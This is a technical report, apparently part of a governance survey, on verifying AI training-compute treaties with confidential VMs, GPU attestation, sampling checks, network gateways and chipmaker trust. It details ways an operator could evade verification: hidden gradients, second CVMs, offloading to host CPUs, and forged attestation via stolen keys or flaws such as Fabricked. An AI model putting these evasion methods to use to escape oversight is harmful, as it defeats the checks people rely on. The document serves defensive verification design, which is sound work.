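A CVM keeps out the hypervisor but not someone with permission to log in. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that an administrator of Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers, can open a session inside a running CVM and act with full privileges. This doesn't change the launch measurement. In a data center under inspection, this administrator works for the operator.

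One system adds a module to the guest's kernel. The hardware's evidence covers the module at startup, and the module later hashes the running machine-learning program and signs the result. A separate attestation service checks the hash before releasing the program's decryption keys. The system also disables features that would let an administrator copy the program's memory.

A governance verifier could use the signed hash even though it has no keys to withhold. But a hash describes the program at one moment, and an attacker who took over the kernel could make the module sign a false one. Hess and colleagues warn of a similar problem with containers, which developers often use to isolate applications. A malicious application that escaped its container into the rest of the CVM could report false measurements for itself. Leaving remote access out of the image is therefore safer than relying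 on repeated measurements to detect intruders.

### From running code to a particular computation

To link its code to a computation, a program has to record its inputs and outputs. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does this for a model that answers queries. The TEE hashes the model's weights at startup. For each answer, it signs a record that ties this hash to the inputs, the fixed instructions, the output and the verifier's nonce. One hash is enough here because the weights never change. Training changes them at every step, so a training program has to hash them repeatedly.

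These records are accurate only if the program follows its own code. A bug might let malicious input redirect the program's execution and produce a false record. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) presents EVOLVE, which guards against this. EVOLVE modifies the program so that its memory writes, and any jumps to destinations computed at runtime, go through a monitor in the trust domain's virtual firmware. The monitor ties its record of the execution to the inputs and outputs in a hardware-attested report. The verifier must trust the monitor, but doesn't have to assume that the whole machine-learning program is free of exploitable bugs.

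Attesting to training also requires identifying a large dataset whose order changes whenever the software shuffles it. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam et al., 2026) uses incremental multiset hashes, which give the same result for the same collection of records in any order. A program can update the hash as it reads each record, and the verifier can then compare the final hash with that of the declared dataset without receiving the data.

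Whether an attested host can prove that its computation obeyed a rule depends on the rule. A measured program can count training steps and stop at a limit, but it can't easily determine whether a dataset teaches a forbidden skill. For that kind of rule, the program's records mainly help an auditor find the right data to examine.

### An attested optimizer update

Suppose an operator fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on a TDX server with eight B200 GPUs, running the Adam optimizer on the host. One of the parameters has the value 0.500, the learning rate is 0.001, and the GPUs return a gradient of 0.2 from the declared data. At the first step, Adam's corrected averages are 0.2 and 0.04, so the new value is

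0.500 − 0.001 × 0.2 / √0.04 = 0.499

Now suppose the host secretly averages in a gradient of −0.3 from another dataset. The combined gradient is −0.05, and the same calculation gives 0.501. The parameter has moved in the opposite direction, but the GPUs' attestation reports don't change.

To rule this out, the verifier would require an approved image with the following parts, all on a read-only verified disk:

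- a minimal kernel and the GPU driver, with no remote login or debugger
- a launcher that starts only listed GPU programs, on batches from the declared dataset
- an optimizer, compiled in advance, that accepts gradients only from the attested GPUs
- fixed settings, including the learning rate, the hash of the starting weights and the maximum number of steps
- a recorder that adds an entry to the log after every step

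For step t, the recorder could compute

L_t = SHA-384(L_{t−1} ‖ t ‖ H(B_t) ‖ J_t ‖ H(g_t) ‖ H(S_t))

H is a hash function, B_t is the batch of data, g_t is the combined gradient, and S_t is the weights and optimizer averages after the update. J_t lists the GPU jobs that computed the gradient, with each GPU's identity and the hashes of its program and launch settings. Each entry includes the one before it, which fixes the order of the steps. The guest puts a hash of L_t and the verifier's nonce in the 64-byte field of its TDX quote. The guest could also extend a runtime register with each entry, which would stop even the recorder from rewriting the log.

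The gradients, weights and averages take 840 GB. Reading them at 200 GB per second, the host memory speed given earlier for H200 servers, would take about four seconds per step. The recorder could avoid an extra pass by hashing each chunk while Adam is working on it, or it could hash the full state less often and leave longer stretches unchecked. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a system that wraps a developer's model, optimizer and training step to produce a proof for a verifier, also handles large records, streaming them straight to the verifier instead of storing them on the training machine.

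Streaming also lets the verifier detect a rollback of the step count. If a physical attacker rolled back the count in memory, the verifier would receive a second, different entry for a step it already had.

A complete log would let the verifier conclude that approved code applied a known number of Adam updates, in order, to known starting weights, and that the gradients came from the listed GPU jobs. If the operator later presented a model whose weights matched the final hash, the verifier would know which run had produced it. An auditor with access to the data could pick a step and repeat it.

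The same program could enforce a limit on computation. Each step on a batch of one million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations on this model, so under a hypothetical limit of 10²¹ operations the program would stop before step 2,381. The verifier would have to add up the totals from successive runs, because otherwise the operator could reset the count by relaunching the CVM.

These conclusions assume that the hardware evidence is genuine, and they don't cover work on other machines or in a second CVM. The hashes don't show what the dataset contains, so someone would have to look at the data to check the operator's description of it.

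### Checking an untrusted GPU by sampling

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with a similar division of labor. The system is meant to certify differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can influence a model. The usual method clips the gradient from each training example to a maximum length C, then adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to skip it and claim it was added.

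In one design, an SEV-SNP virtual machine holds the optimizer and the official copy of the model, and the GPU is not attested. Running the optimizer inside a TEE is not enough by itself, because a dishonest company could train a second model without noise and send the TEE forged gradients that steer the official model toward it. The TEE would apply every update correctly and certify the result.

The TEE therefore repeats some of the GPU's work:

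1. The TEE's seed determines the batch. The GPU computes the clipped gradients and sends their average to the TEE.
2. The TEE rejects any average longer than C, apart from a small allowance for rounding.
3. The TEE then decides at random, with probability p, whether to recompute this step. The GPU has already committed to its answer, so it can't behave honestly only when checked.
4. The TEE adds the noise and updates the model. It sends the GPU the seed for the noise so that the GPU can make the same update to its own copy.
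5. The recomputation runs in the background while training continues. The TEE certifies the final model only if every check passes.

If the GPU forges M steps badly enough to fail a check, the probability that the TEE catches at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^M

With p = 0.1, this is 10% for one forged step, 65% for ten and 99.5% for 50.

An honest GPU and CPU also give slightly different answers because they round and add numbers in different ways. The TEE has to tolerate these small differences, and a dishonest GPU could hide small changes among them. Ge and colleagues therefore have the TEE keep a running total of the differences and abort when the total is too high. For their GPT-2 models, the probability that hidden changes add up to more than 9.5 times C without stopping the run is at most 5%.

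On eight language tasks with GPT-2 and RoBERTa models, checking 10% of steps made training take 4.4% to 14.9% longer than the same private training on a GPU without checks. Training entirely inside the CPU's TEE would have taken an estimated 8.0 to 9.2 times as long, based on extrapolation from a few steps.

The random checks could be useful in governance because they don't depend on the GPU's own evidence. They could bring older GPUs into a verification scheme, or catch a newer one whose attestation was false. It is less clear that they would work for large models. Ge and colleagues used one GPU and models with at most a few hundred million parameters, and they fine-tuned the language models with a method that trains only a small number of added parameters. One check on their largest RoBERTa model took roughly 560 seconds on a single CPU core. If the time grew in proportion to model size,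 a check on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 30 core-hours, and large runs also use bigger batches. A verifier might have to recompute on trusted GPUs instead.

The tolerance for occasional cheating doesn't carry over easily to treaty verification either. Ge and colleagues accept that fewer than 50 forged steps may escape detection, because in their tests 50 forged steps gained the company less than one percentage point of performance on all but one task. They tested attempts to recover accuracy lost to the noise and don't claim that the result holds for every attack. A treaty verifier might worry that an operator could teach a model something dangerous in a few steps. To catch a single forged step with 99% probability, the verifier would have to check 99% of all steps.

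The TEE would also have to keep track of failed runs. An operator that forged ten steps would escape detection about one time in three, so it could keep trying until it succeeded. Ge and colleagues propose that the TEE store a permanent record of failure, but this requires storage that the operator can't roll back. Reporting the start of every run to the verifier would also prevent unlimited attempts.

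### Keeping training code private

Most of these methods require someone to read the code behind the hashes. Developers may refuse to share it because training code can reveal valuable techniques, and a state is unlikely to show it to a rival state's inspectors.

Both sides could agree on an auditor who inspects the code privately and publishes only the approved hashes. The verifier can then compare hashes without seeing the code. Meta's service is a partial precedent. Meta publishes hashes of its model weights and prompts but shows the contents only to security reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements. Trail of Bits had full access to the source code during its audit.

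The audit's initial review took 12 engineer-weeks and covered the system at one point in time, whereas developers change their training code constantly. A treaty auditor would also have to control or reproduce the build, because a single altered instruction can be enough for a backdoor. The parties to a treaty would have to find an auditor they both trusted with their secrets, whereas Meta chose and paid its own.

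Developers could reduce the amount of code that needs inspection by splitting their software into two parts. A small, stable program would launch GPU jobs, record them and enforce limits, and both sides could review it openly. The private training code would run with fewer privileges and could reach the GPUs only through that program. Hess and colleagues reviewed a similar proposal from Meta to package applications separately from the base image, so that a change to one would not require a new review of the other. They warned about applications escaping from their containers. The same risk applies here, so the boundary between the two parts would need careful review.

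Gloria Z leaves open whether an auditor can judge software reliably when parts of it are secret. The answer probably depends on what the agreement limits. If it caps total computation, the open program could record how long each GPU was busy and multiply that time by the GPU's maximum speed, which gives an upper bound without revealing the training method. If it bans particular training data or techniques, the auditor would also need to see the private code and data.

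## How to tell whether host computation is left outside

A report from a confidential virtual machine (CVM) identifies the software in one guest. The same host can run other guests, and the same building can hold servers that have sent the verifier no evidence. Petrie and Aarne point out that TEEs make workload records harder to falsify but don't stop a developer from using other software. The verifier therefore needs separate evidence of completeness, meaning that no relevant computation happens outside the attested machines and software.

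*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets a goal of ruling out large undeclared uses of declared clusters. Finding undeclared clusters is a separate problem. A limit on unexplained computation could prevent the training of a whole second model, which takes a great deal of arithmetic, but no such limit would catch an undeclared gradient mixed into a declared run, which takes very little.

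### Where computation can remain

| Place | What it could do | Why the CVM's report doesn't show it |
|---|---|---|
| Another virtual machine on the same host | Train a model on spare cores, or use a GPU between declared jobs | The report measures one guest, and CVMs cannot inspect each other |
| The host's own software | Run any program next to the hypervisor | The report leaves out the hypervisor, because a CVM is meant to be safe without trusting it |
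| Network processors | Change or combine gradients in transit | Network cards and switches run their own firmware |
| Separate CPU servers | Train a small model, or run the optimizer for an unattested host | They are different machines |

Gloria Z calls a second confidential virtual machine (CVM) a "gaping hole" in plans to verify data centers with TEEs. The hypervisor can start another CVM that runs a different model or skips all monitoring, and isolation hides that CVM as well as it hides the approved one. An operator could also attest a GPU, finish the declared job, then reset the GPU and give it to another guest. The approved guest would detect the loss of the GPU because the reset destroys the session keys, but a verifier that requested only one report, at the start, would not detect it.

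Network processors have little computing capacity, but data passes through them. According to Petrie and Aarne, modern network cards such as NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 have programmable processors and handle up to 800 gigabits per second. Some switches also run calculations on the data they forward.

At that speed, a separate CPU server could run the optimizer. The gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model occupy 140 GB at two bytes each, so sending them over one such link would take 1.4 seconds, and returning the new weights would take another 1.4 seconds. An unattested host could offload the optimizer this way freely, but an attested guest could do so only if its approved program allowed it.

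### How much 1% of a cluster can do

Agreements on AI usually measure training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up the work. Gloria Z, who wrote in June 2026 as a fellow of the technical governance program at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated what a small gap in the accounting would allow. A data center has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the operator hides 1% of their work:

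0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

Gloria Z's figure of "about 100 days" is roughly right. The target of 10²⁴ FLOP comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban larger training runs. The draft would also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP and monitor training above 10²² FLOP. Its estimate of around a week for a 10²² FLOP run on 16 H100s implies the same 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each GPU, which is close to full speed. At 40% of that rate, the hidden GPUs would need 289 days.

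The result depends heavily on the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them name thresholds, and their outright bans on training start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If T is the limit, C is the cluster's total speed and t is the period that the verifier cares about, the largest share that can safely go unexplained is

f = T ÷ (C × t)

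For this cluster over one year, the permitted share f is 0.32% with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and 3.2% with a limit of 10²⁵. The whole cluster would need more than three years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷. For a cluster ten times larger, each permitted share would be one tenth as large.

### What the host CPUs can do

With eight GPUs and two CPUs per server, the same cluster has 1,250 servers and 2,500 host CPUs. For the CPUs together to match the hidden 1% of GPUs, each would have to sustain 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

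A CPU's peak speed is its number of cores times its clock speed times the operations each core can do per cycle. Suppose, in round numbers, that a hypothetical CPU has 64 cores, runs at 2 billion cycles per second and does 1,000 low-precision operations per core per cycle. That many operations per cycle would require built-in matrix hardware. The CPU's peak would be 1.28 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. All 2,500 CPUs together would reach 3.2 × 10¹⁷, about 3% of the GPUs' total.

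Real programs run slower than the assumed peak, often because they wait for memory. To reach it, a server's two CPUs would have to do about 1,280 operations for every byte they fetched at 200 GB per second. An H200 running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second needs only about 210 operations per byte because its memory is much faster. Matrix multiplication can reuse data many times, but the optimizer update hardly reuses any. *SuperOffload* reports updating 8 billion parameters in 0.608 seconds on a Grace CPU, which is roughly 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second if updating each parameter takes about 15 operations.

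| Undeclared capacity | FLOP per second | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the GPUs | 10¹⁷ | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| All host CPUs, at the assumed peak | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 9 hours | 3.6 days | 36 days |
| All host CPUs, at 10% of the assumed peak | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.6 days | 36 days | 1 year |
| All host CPUs, at the Grace optimizer rate | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 231 days | 6 years | 63 years |

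The optimizer rate underestimates how fast the CPUs could run training, which is mostly matrix multiplication, and the peak rate overestimates it. The two differ so much that a verifier should measure the declared server model by running a real training program on its CPUs. The table is also a worst case, since it assumes every host CPU stops its declared work and ignores the time that 1,250 servers would spend exchanging data. Even so, under a limit as strict as 10²⁴ FLOP, a verifier can't dismiss the hosts just because GPUs are faster, though it probably can under a limit of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷.

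### Measuring the whole machine

Measured boot can cover the host as well as the guest, with a physical TPM storing the measurements. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025), a survey from a research mentorship program, describes attestation services that can collect such measurements from thousands of servers. Some systems can also restart the chain of measurements without rebooting, which would suit a training run that lasts weeks.

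To use this for completeness, the verifier would approve a hypervisor that starts only listed guests and logs every launch. This would address both the second virtual machine and stray programs on the host. But the verifier would then have to trust the hypervisor, a large program that CVMs were designed to avoid trusting. A flaw in the hypervisor could let the operator start an unlisted guest after the measurement. The network cards and the baseboard management controller also run separate firmware, so the verifier would need reports from them too.

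### Giving one guest the whole machine

Another approach is to leave the hypervisor unmeasured and give one approved guest nearly all the cores and memory, so that little remains for anything else.

The guest can check its memory fairly well. TDX and SEV-SNP both record a single owner for each physical page, so if a guest has accepted 1.9 TB of private pages, no other guest holds them. On a server with 2 TB, that would leave only 0.1 TB outside the guest. But the guest can't verify how much memory is installed, and a DGX B300 can hold 4 TB. Somebody has to open the server and look, or trust measured firmware to report the total.

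Cores are harder to check, because the hypervisor still controls when each of the guest's virtual cores runs. It could pause the guest and use the physical cores for something else. The guest could check for lost time by running calculations of known length while a remote verifier times them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests this kind of method on GPUs, using four workloads: parallel puzzles, calculations that must run in sequence, matrix multiplication, and hashing that slows down if the data is not in the GPU's own memory. None of them needs trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters, but the results are statistical indicators, not proof. On a host, the test would also have to keep the cores busy, because the hypervisor could use idle cores without delaying the approved guest's work.

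### Admitting only attested machines to the network

A separate CPU server can't contribute to a declared training run if it can't communicate with the machines in the run. Petrie and Aarne propose a protocol they call encrypted cluster formation, which works as follows:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others.
2. Each device looks up the public keys of its approved partners, either in a local table or from an outside authority that can also set limits on bandwidth or time.
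3. Each device generates a session key for the data it will send, encrypts that key for each approved partner, and distributes it.
4. The partners decrypt the key and use it to read the incoming data.

They designed the protocol for their own proposed security hardware, but an attested guest could play the same role in current servers, where confidential mode already routes traffic between servers through the CVM. A machine without an approved key could neither read the gradients nor insert its own. Switches that compute on the data would also need to attest and hold keys.

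The protocol assumes that every device keeps its keys safe. Each sender shares one key with all its partners, which makes it efficient to send the same data to many machines, but one compromised partner could read or forge that sender's traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of what they have sent. Network admission also does not address computation that needs no connection to the attested cluster, so the excluded CPU servers could still train a model among themselves.

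A cap on bandwidth avoids having to explain every workload. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a group of chips with slow enough links to the outside cannot take part in a larger parallel training run, regardless of what its operator declares. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference (the use of a finished model). It also cites a prototype by the engineering firm Amodo that uses data processing units (network cards with their own processors) to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays. The cap applies to the group's hosts as well as its GPUs if it covers all their links, but it doesn't restrict work that fits inside the group.

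### Counting machines and operations

Only a physical check can find a server that never connects to anything the verifier monitors. Ruiloba Portilla lists several: tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, inspecting a building's design during construction, placing cameras in data centers and inspecting suspicious sites. Inspectors may miss a well-hidden site, and chips already sold are difficult to trace. These methods also suit accelerators better than CPUs, which are in every computer. Inspectors could realistically list every server in a declared data center but not every CPU in a country, so governance of CPU work can't extend much beyond declared sites.

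The verifier can try to account for all the computing capacity inside those walls. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a developer proves what each of its workloads was and shows that together they used the data centers' full capacity. The operator of the cluster above would have to account for 99.7% of its capacity to rule out a 10²⁴ FLOP run within a year.

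Ordinary inefficiency makes that very difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of recomputation, in which a GPU repeats some operations to save memory. A training step takes roughly six operations per parameter and token, two of them in the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass raises the total to roughly eight. An operator that claimed to repeat it but stored the results instead would have a quarter of its declared operations free for other work. Host computation is even harder to check, because loading data and launching GPU programs have no standard operation count.

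Physical measurements can help check the totals, but not to within a fraction of a percent. Ruiloba Portilla notes that power and temperature sensors have large error margins and are suited to detecting large violations. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training. Classifiers that use several signals have recognized training with up to 95% accuracy, but nobody was trying to fool them in those tests.

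In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that even accurate totals would be too coarse, because they reveal little about which model ran or what it did. The objection is fair for rules about how models are used. For a simple cap on training, totals are what the verifier needs, and the difficulty is measuring them precisely.

### Secrecy against monitoring

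Features that keep a customer's data secret also remove information that a verifier could use. The hypervisor can't read a CVM's memory, so monitoring software on the host can't tell what the CVM is computing. Ansari notes that the H100 has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and NVLink and PCIe traffic, which are close to what compute accounting requires. NVIDIA's confidential mode turns these counters off by design, and a GPU with them turned on fails attestation.

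NVIDIA has good reason to turn off performance counters. Gloria Z cites CounterSEVeillance, an attack that recovered secrets from AMD's CVMs by watching these counters, which can reveal secrets because some operations behave differently depending on the data. A verifier that demanded detailed counters from every machine would expose developers' models and their customers' messages to that risk.

Confidential mode also limits what outside monitors can read. Petrie and Aarne consider plugging a monitoring device into a spare PCIe slot to read the GPU's memory, but they note that confidential mode blocks such reads and that NVIDIA might have to change the mode to allow them. A monitor on the PCIe link would get only ciphertext.

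The conflict is less severe for quantities than for content. The hypervisor assigns cores and memory to every guest, so a measured hypervisor could report how much processor time and memory each one used without reading its data. The attested guest could report what that time was for. An unapproved CVM would then show up as processor time with no matching declaration, even if nobody could see inside it. Coarse totals, such as one figure per hour, should also reveal much less about the data than counters that software can read thousands of times a second.

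### A guarantee processor in front of the accelerator

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would assume that the host is hostile, whereas all the remedies above try to control it. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favor, a guarantee processor reads everything that passes through an "interlock", the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a malicious CPU could send unlogged instructions to an honest AI chip. An interlock would log those instructions whatever software the host was running.

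This hardware is still a proposal. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype, but it measures power. They suggest that a modified network card could serve as the interlock. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much performance drops when all of a chip's traffic passes through a guarantee processor.

One use would be to count the operations behind a model. Each interlock keeps a list of the accelerators whose work could have influenced its data, with the highest count it has seen for each, and sends the list with any data. Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. With separate entries, the list records 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A list for a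 million accelerators would take about 30 MB.

The count includes only accelerator operations, so anything from the host is outside data. Petrie and Aarne note that an operator could use outside data to bring in results from another training run. They propose that either an auditor must explain the data or the system must delay it. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, an operator that restarted from its own saved results would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The system would admit small amounts of unexplained data and keep a running total of them.

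Optimizer offloading doesn't fit these rules. In a 70-billion-parameter run, the host returns 140 GB of new weights at every step. That is far too much data to leave unexplained, and it can't be delayed because the next step uses it. The operator would have to keep the optimizer on the accelerators, attest the host, or let the guarantee processor check the update.

Checking could be cheap. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor recompute random parts of an accelerator's work, and the same idea extends to the host because Adam treats each parameter separately. The gradients leave through the interlock and the new weights return through it. For a secret sample of one parameter in a million, 70,000 in all, the guarantee processor could keep its own copy of Adam's two averages and calculate what each new weight should be. The copies would take less than 1 MB. If the host altered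 one parameter in 10,000, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^70,000 ≈ 99.9%

Mixing in a gradient from another dataset would change nearly every parameter, so the check would catch it almost at once unless the changes were small enough to pass as rounding error. In a run with many GPUs, the interlocks would first have to combine their gradients for the sampled parameters. The check would not reveal a separate model that the host trained on its own cores, because that work never passes through an interlock.

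### Recomputing a sample of the work

Cankaya's proposal requires no new chips and no trust in the operator's servers. Network taps record hashes of the traffic between machines, while the operator stores the data itself. Later, the verifier picks random samples, and the operator must enter the matching data into an isolated facility, where other computers repeat the work and compare the results. The verifier learns only an agreed summary. Cankaya assumes the operator wants to stay undetected, so the system only has to catch enough violations to make cheating too risky.

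Repeating a training step can check its result regardless of which processor produced it. If the operator recorded the step's weights, optimizer averages and data, repeating it would expose a host that had added a hidden gradient. But network taps would not capture those records in a single eight-GPU server, because the gradients and weights travel between GPU and host inside the machine. The operator would have to commit to the host's state at regular intervals, for example by sending hashes of it through a tap.

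Undeclared work leaves no record to sample, so a related design tries to detect it through the traffic it sends out of the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that hashes all traffic entering or leaving the data center. Passive optical splitters let the operator confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. The gateway also overwrites parts of the network headers that could carry hidden messages with random numbers that both sides help generate, so neither can choose them. The verifier can later demand the data behind any hash and check that a declared workload explains it.

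The gateway covers GPUs, host CPUs, network processors and undeclared servers, as long as they are inside the building. It stops them from sending out the results of hidden work, but not from doing the work. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared data centers out of scope and assume that guards and sensors prevent other ways of getting data out. The 140 GB of weights in a finished 70-billion-parameter model would fit on a portable drive, so the design depends on controlling what people carry out of the building.

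## Whom and what the verifier must trust

A verifier that follows the acceptance policy for an eight-GPU server checks signatures, versions and hashes. All of these checks would pass if someone had signed false measurements with a genuine key. The verifier must therefore trust everyone who could do that, including the companies that make the chips and certify their keys, and the governments that can give those companies orders. It must also trust that the operator cannot extract a key from a chip in its own building.

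### Two threat models

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA wrote theirs for cloud customers. Gloria Z describes the attacker in that setting as a dishonest provider that wants to cut corners. Under a treaty, the attacker is a state that wants to train models secretly. It may have had access to the data center long before the verifier arrived and may have influence over the chipmakers.

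| | Commercial cloud | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who relies on the evidence | A tenant that rents the machine | A verifier that doesn't use the machine |
| Who is under suspicion | The cloud operator or one of its employees | The operator, perhaps with its government's help |
| Who chooses the software | The tenant | The operator, subject to the verifier's approval |
| What the attacker wants | The tenant's data, models and keys | False evidence about its own computation |
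| Physical access | Brief, and risky for the employee | Unlimited, with a laboratory if the operator is a state |
| Influence over the chipmaker | That of an ordinary customer | Possibly that of the chipmaker's own government |
| What the honest party can do | Withhold its secrets or change provider | Reject the evidence and ask for an inspection |

Ordinary precautions are much less useful in the governance case. Locked cages and security cameras deter a dishonest employee, but here the operator holds the keys and employs the people watching the cameras. Chipmakers also have little commercial reason to defend a machine against its owner. Gloria Z expects that companies would gain little from protecting their products against such extreme attackers, and that an attacker would first look for neglected maintenance tasks such as key revocation.

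### When a leak becomes a forgery

The worst outcome for a verifier is forged evidence, because evidence is all it gets from the machine. This differs from a cloud tenant, whose worst outcome is usually that somebody reads its data.

If the operator of the fine-tuning server can forge a TDX quote, the server can pass every row of the policy while the host runs an unapproved program and sends the GPUs any work the operator chooses. The operator fills in the approved measurements, the current security version and the correct hash of the nonce, guest key and GPU reports. The eight GPUs add genuine reports, which pass because their firmware is in order. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers who published the TEE.fail attack in 2025 as saying that their attack on the CPU "also breaks GPU attestation", because NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on the confidential virtual machine (CVM).

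The most serious leak for a verifier is therefore that of a signing key. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can produce valid reports for any measurements without having the chip.

The number of machines a stolen key affects depends on the key and on the verifier's records. A key from a single CPU carries that CPU's identity. If the verifier checks only that the hardware is genuine, the operator can use that key to sign reports for every server in the building, but if the verifier matches each report to an inventory, the key works for only one server. AMD's VLEK certificates contain no chip identifier, so the inventory check wouldn't work for them. A manufacturer's certifying key is more dangerous than any of these because its holder can create any number of new identities.

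A stolen key remains useful until the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes it. The thief owns the chip, so he has every reason to hide the theft, and the verifier might hear about it only months later from a researcher or an informant. It would then have to doubt every report since it was last sure the key was safe. The forged quotes would be worthless, but if the operator had stored the inputs and intermediate results of its declared work, an auditor could still recompute some of that work.

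### From chip design to revocation

Several parties handle a key before it signs anything. At each step, the verifier has to assume something that the manufacturer and operator, acting together, could make false.

| Link | What the verifier assumes | What a cooperating manufacturer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The circuits and built-in code work as documented | Add a hidden way to sign false measurements |
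| Manufacture | The factory made the design that reviewers saw | Alter the chips during fabrication or packaging |
| Key installation | No copy of the chip's secret exists elsewhere | Keep a copy and give it to the operator |
| Certificate authority | Every certified key belongs to a genuine chip | Certify a key made on an ordinary computer |
| Firmware updates | The new version reports measurements correctly | Sign a version that misreports them |
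| Revocation | The manufacturer revokes stolen keys promptly, and only those | Leave a stolen key valid, or revoke an honest operator's key |

Outsiders can check very little of the first two links. Gloria Z, who considers hardware auditability the biggest problem with TEEs in governance, notes that the design, supply chain and manufacture of these chips are opaque to the people who use them. Under a treaty, an auditor could inspect the factory, but everybody else would then have to trust the auditor. More than one company is also involved, because AMD and NVIDIA design chips and pay others to make them. According to Ansari, TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate the manufacture of advanced logic chips.

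Key installation worries Gloria Z most. If a factory kept a copy of a chip's secret, even a laboratory that took the chip apart would find no sign of it. One alternative is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret from tiny random differences between chips, so that nobody has to install one. Ansari reports that its security and feasibility still need research. Even with such a circuit, a certificate authority could still certify a key that had never been inside a chip.

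A verifier can limit what a certificate authority could do by recording each chip's public key during an inspection and refusing any other key later. On AMD processors, this key (the VCEK) changes whenever the firmware does, so an inspector would have to return after each update or trust AMD's certificate for the new key.

The verifier can't refuse firmware updates, because old versions have known flaws, but each update is new code that it accepts on the manufacturer's signature. Intel (2026) issued updates in August for high-severity flaws in some TDX modules that could disclose information or let an attacker gain privileges. AMD (2026) published a bulletin in May with firmware updates for several flaws in its EPYC processors. Sometimes the signature check itself is faulty. In an advisory on an earlier flaw, AMD disclosed that its processors didn't properly verify signatures on microcode,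 the lowest layer of a CPU's instructions. Anyone with administrator access, which an operator under inspection always has, could have loaded malicious microcode and undermined an SEV-SNP guest.

A manufacturer might leave a key valid that should be revoked, as a favor to its government. It could also revoke the keys of a foreign operator that had done nothing wrong, leaving that operator unable to prove its compliance. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist any scheme that gives chip-producing states this leverage.

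Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all have their headquarters in the United States, so some governments would trust the same evidence more than others. An American verifier checking a Chinese operator with American chips has reason to trust the manufacturers and would mainly worry about what the operator does to the hardware. A Chinese verifier checking an American operator has to consider every row of the table, because the US government could give orders to both the manufacturer and the operator. Gloria Z thinks that relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable in a treaty. If Chinese data centers used Chinese chips, an American verifier would face the same problem.

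A verifier from a third state that distrusts both sides is in the same position as the Chinese verifier, whichever chips the operator uses, unless the chipmaker and the operator come from rival states. Each then has a motive to expose the other, which would help prevent forgery. The rivalry would not help with secrecy, because the operator might fear that the foreign chips leak its models.

In a server with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, the verifier must trust both companies to be honest, because neither confirms what the other has signed. Intel's signature covers the TDX module and the guest's measurements, and NVIDIA's covers the GPU's firmware.

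### False attestation in 2026

Researchers forged attestation on Intel's and AMD's systems in 2026. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a malicious host could produce false attestation reports on AMD SEV-SNP servers using software alone, in an attack called Fabricked. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that they confirmed the attack on AMD's Zen 5 server processors and told AMD about it in August 2025.

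AMD's April 14 advisory, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), states that the attacker needs administrative privileges on the machine. It lists firmware fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series of server processors, released between late November and mid-December 2025, and gives the minimum firmware version that a verifier should require for each series. A verifier that enforces those minimums should exclude the vulnerable machines.

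The fix therefore works for governance as well as for cloud customers, but AMD published its advisory about eight months after the researchers reported the flaw. During that time, a verifier that relied on public information would have accepted attestation reports that an operator could forge. A state whose own experts had found the flaw first could have used it for longer.

AMD gave the flaw a severity score of 5.9 out of 10, and its advisory mentions the guest's integrity but not forged reports. Such scores rank flaws by their effect on ordinary users, so a verifier can't use them to set its priorities. It needs its own experts to read each advisory and check whether the flaw lets an operator forge evidence.

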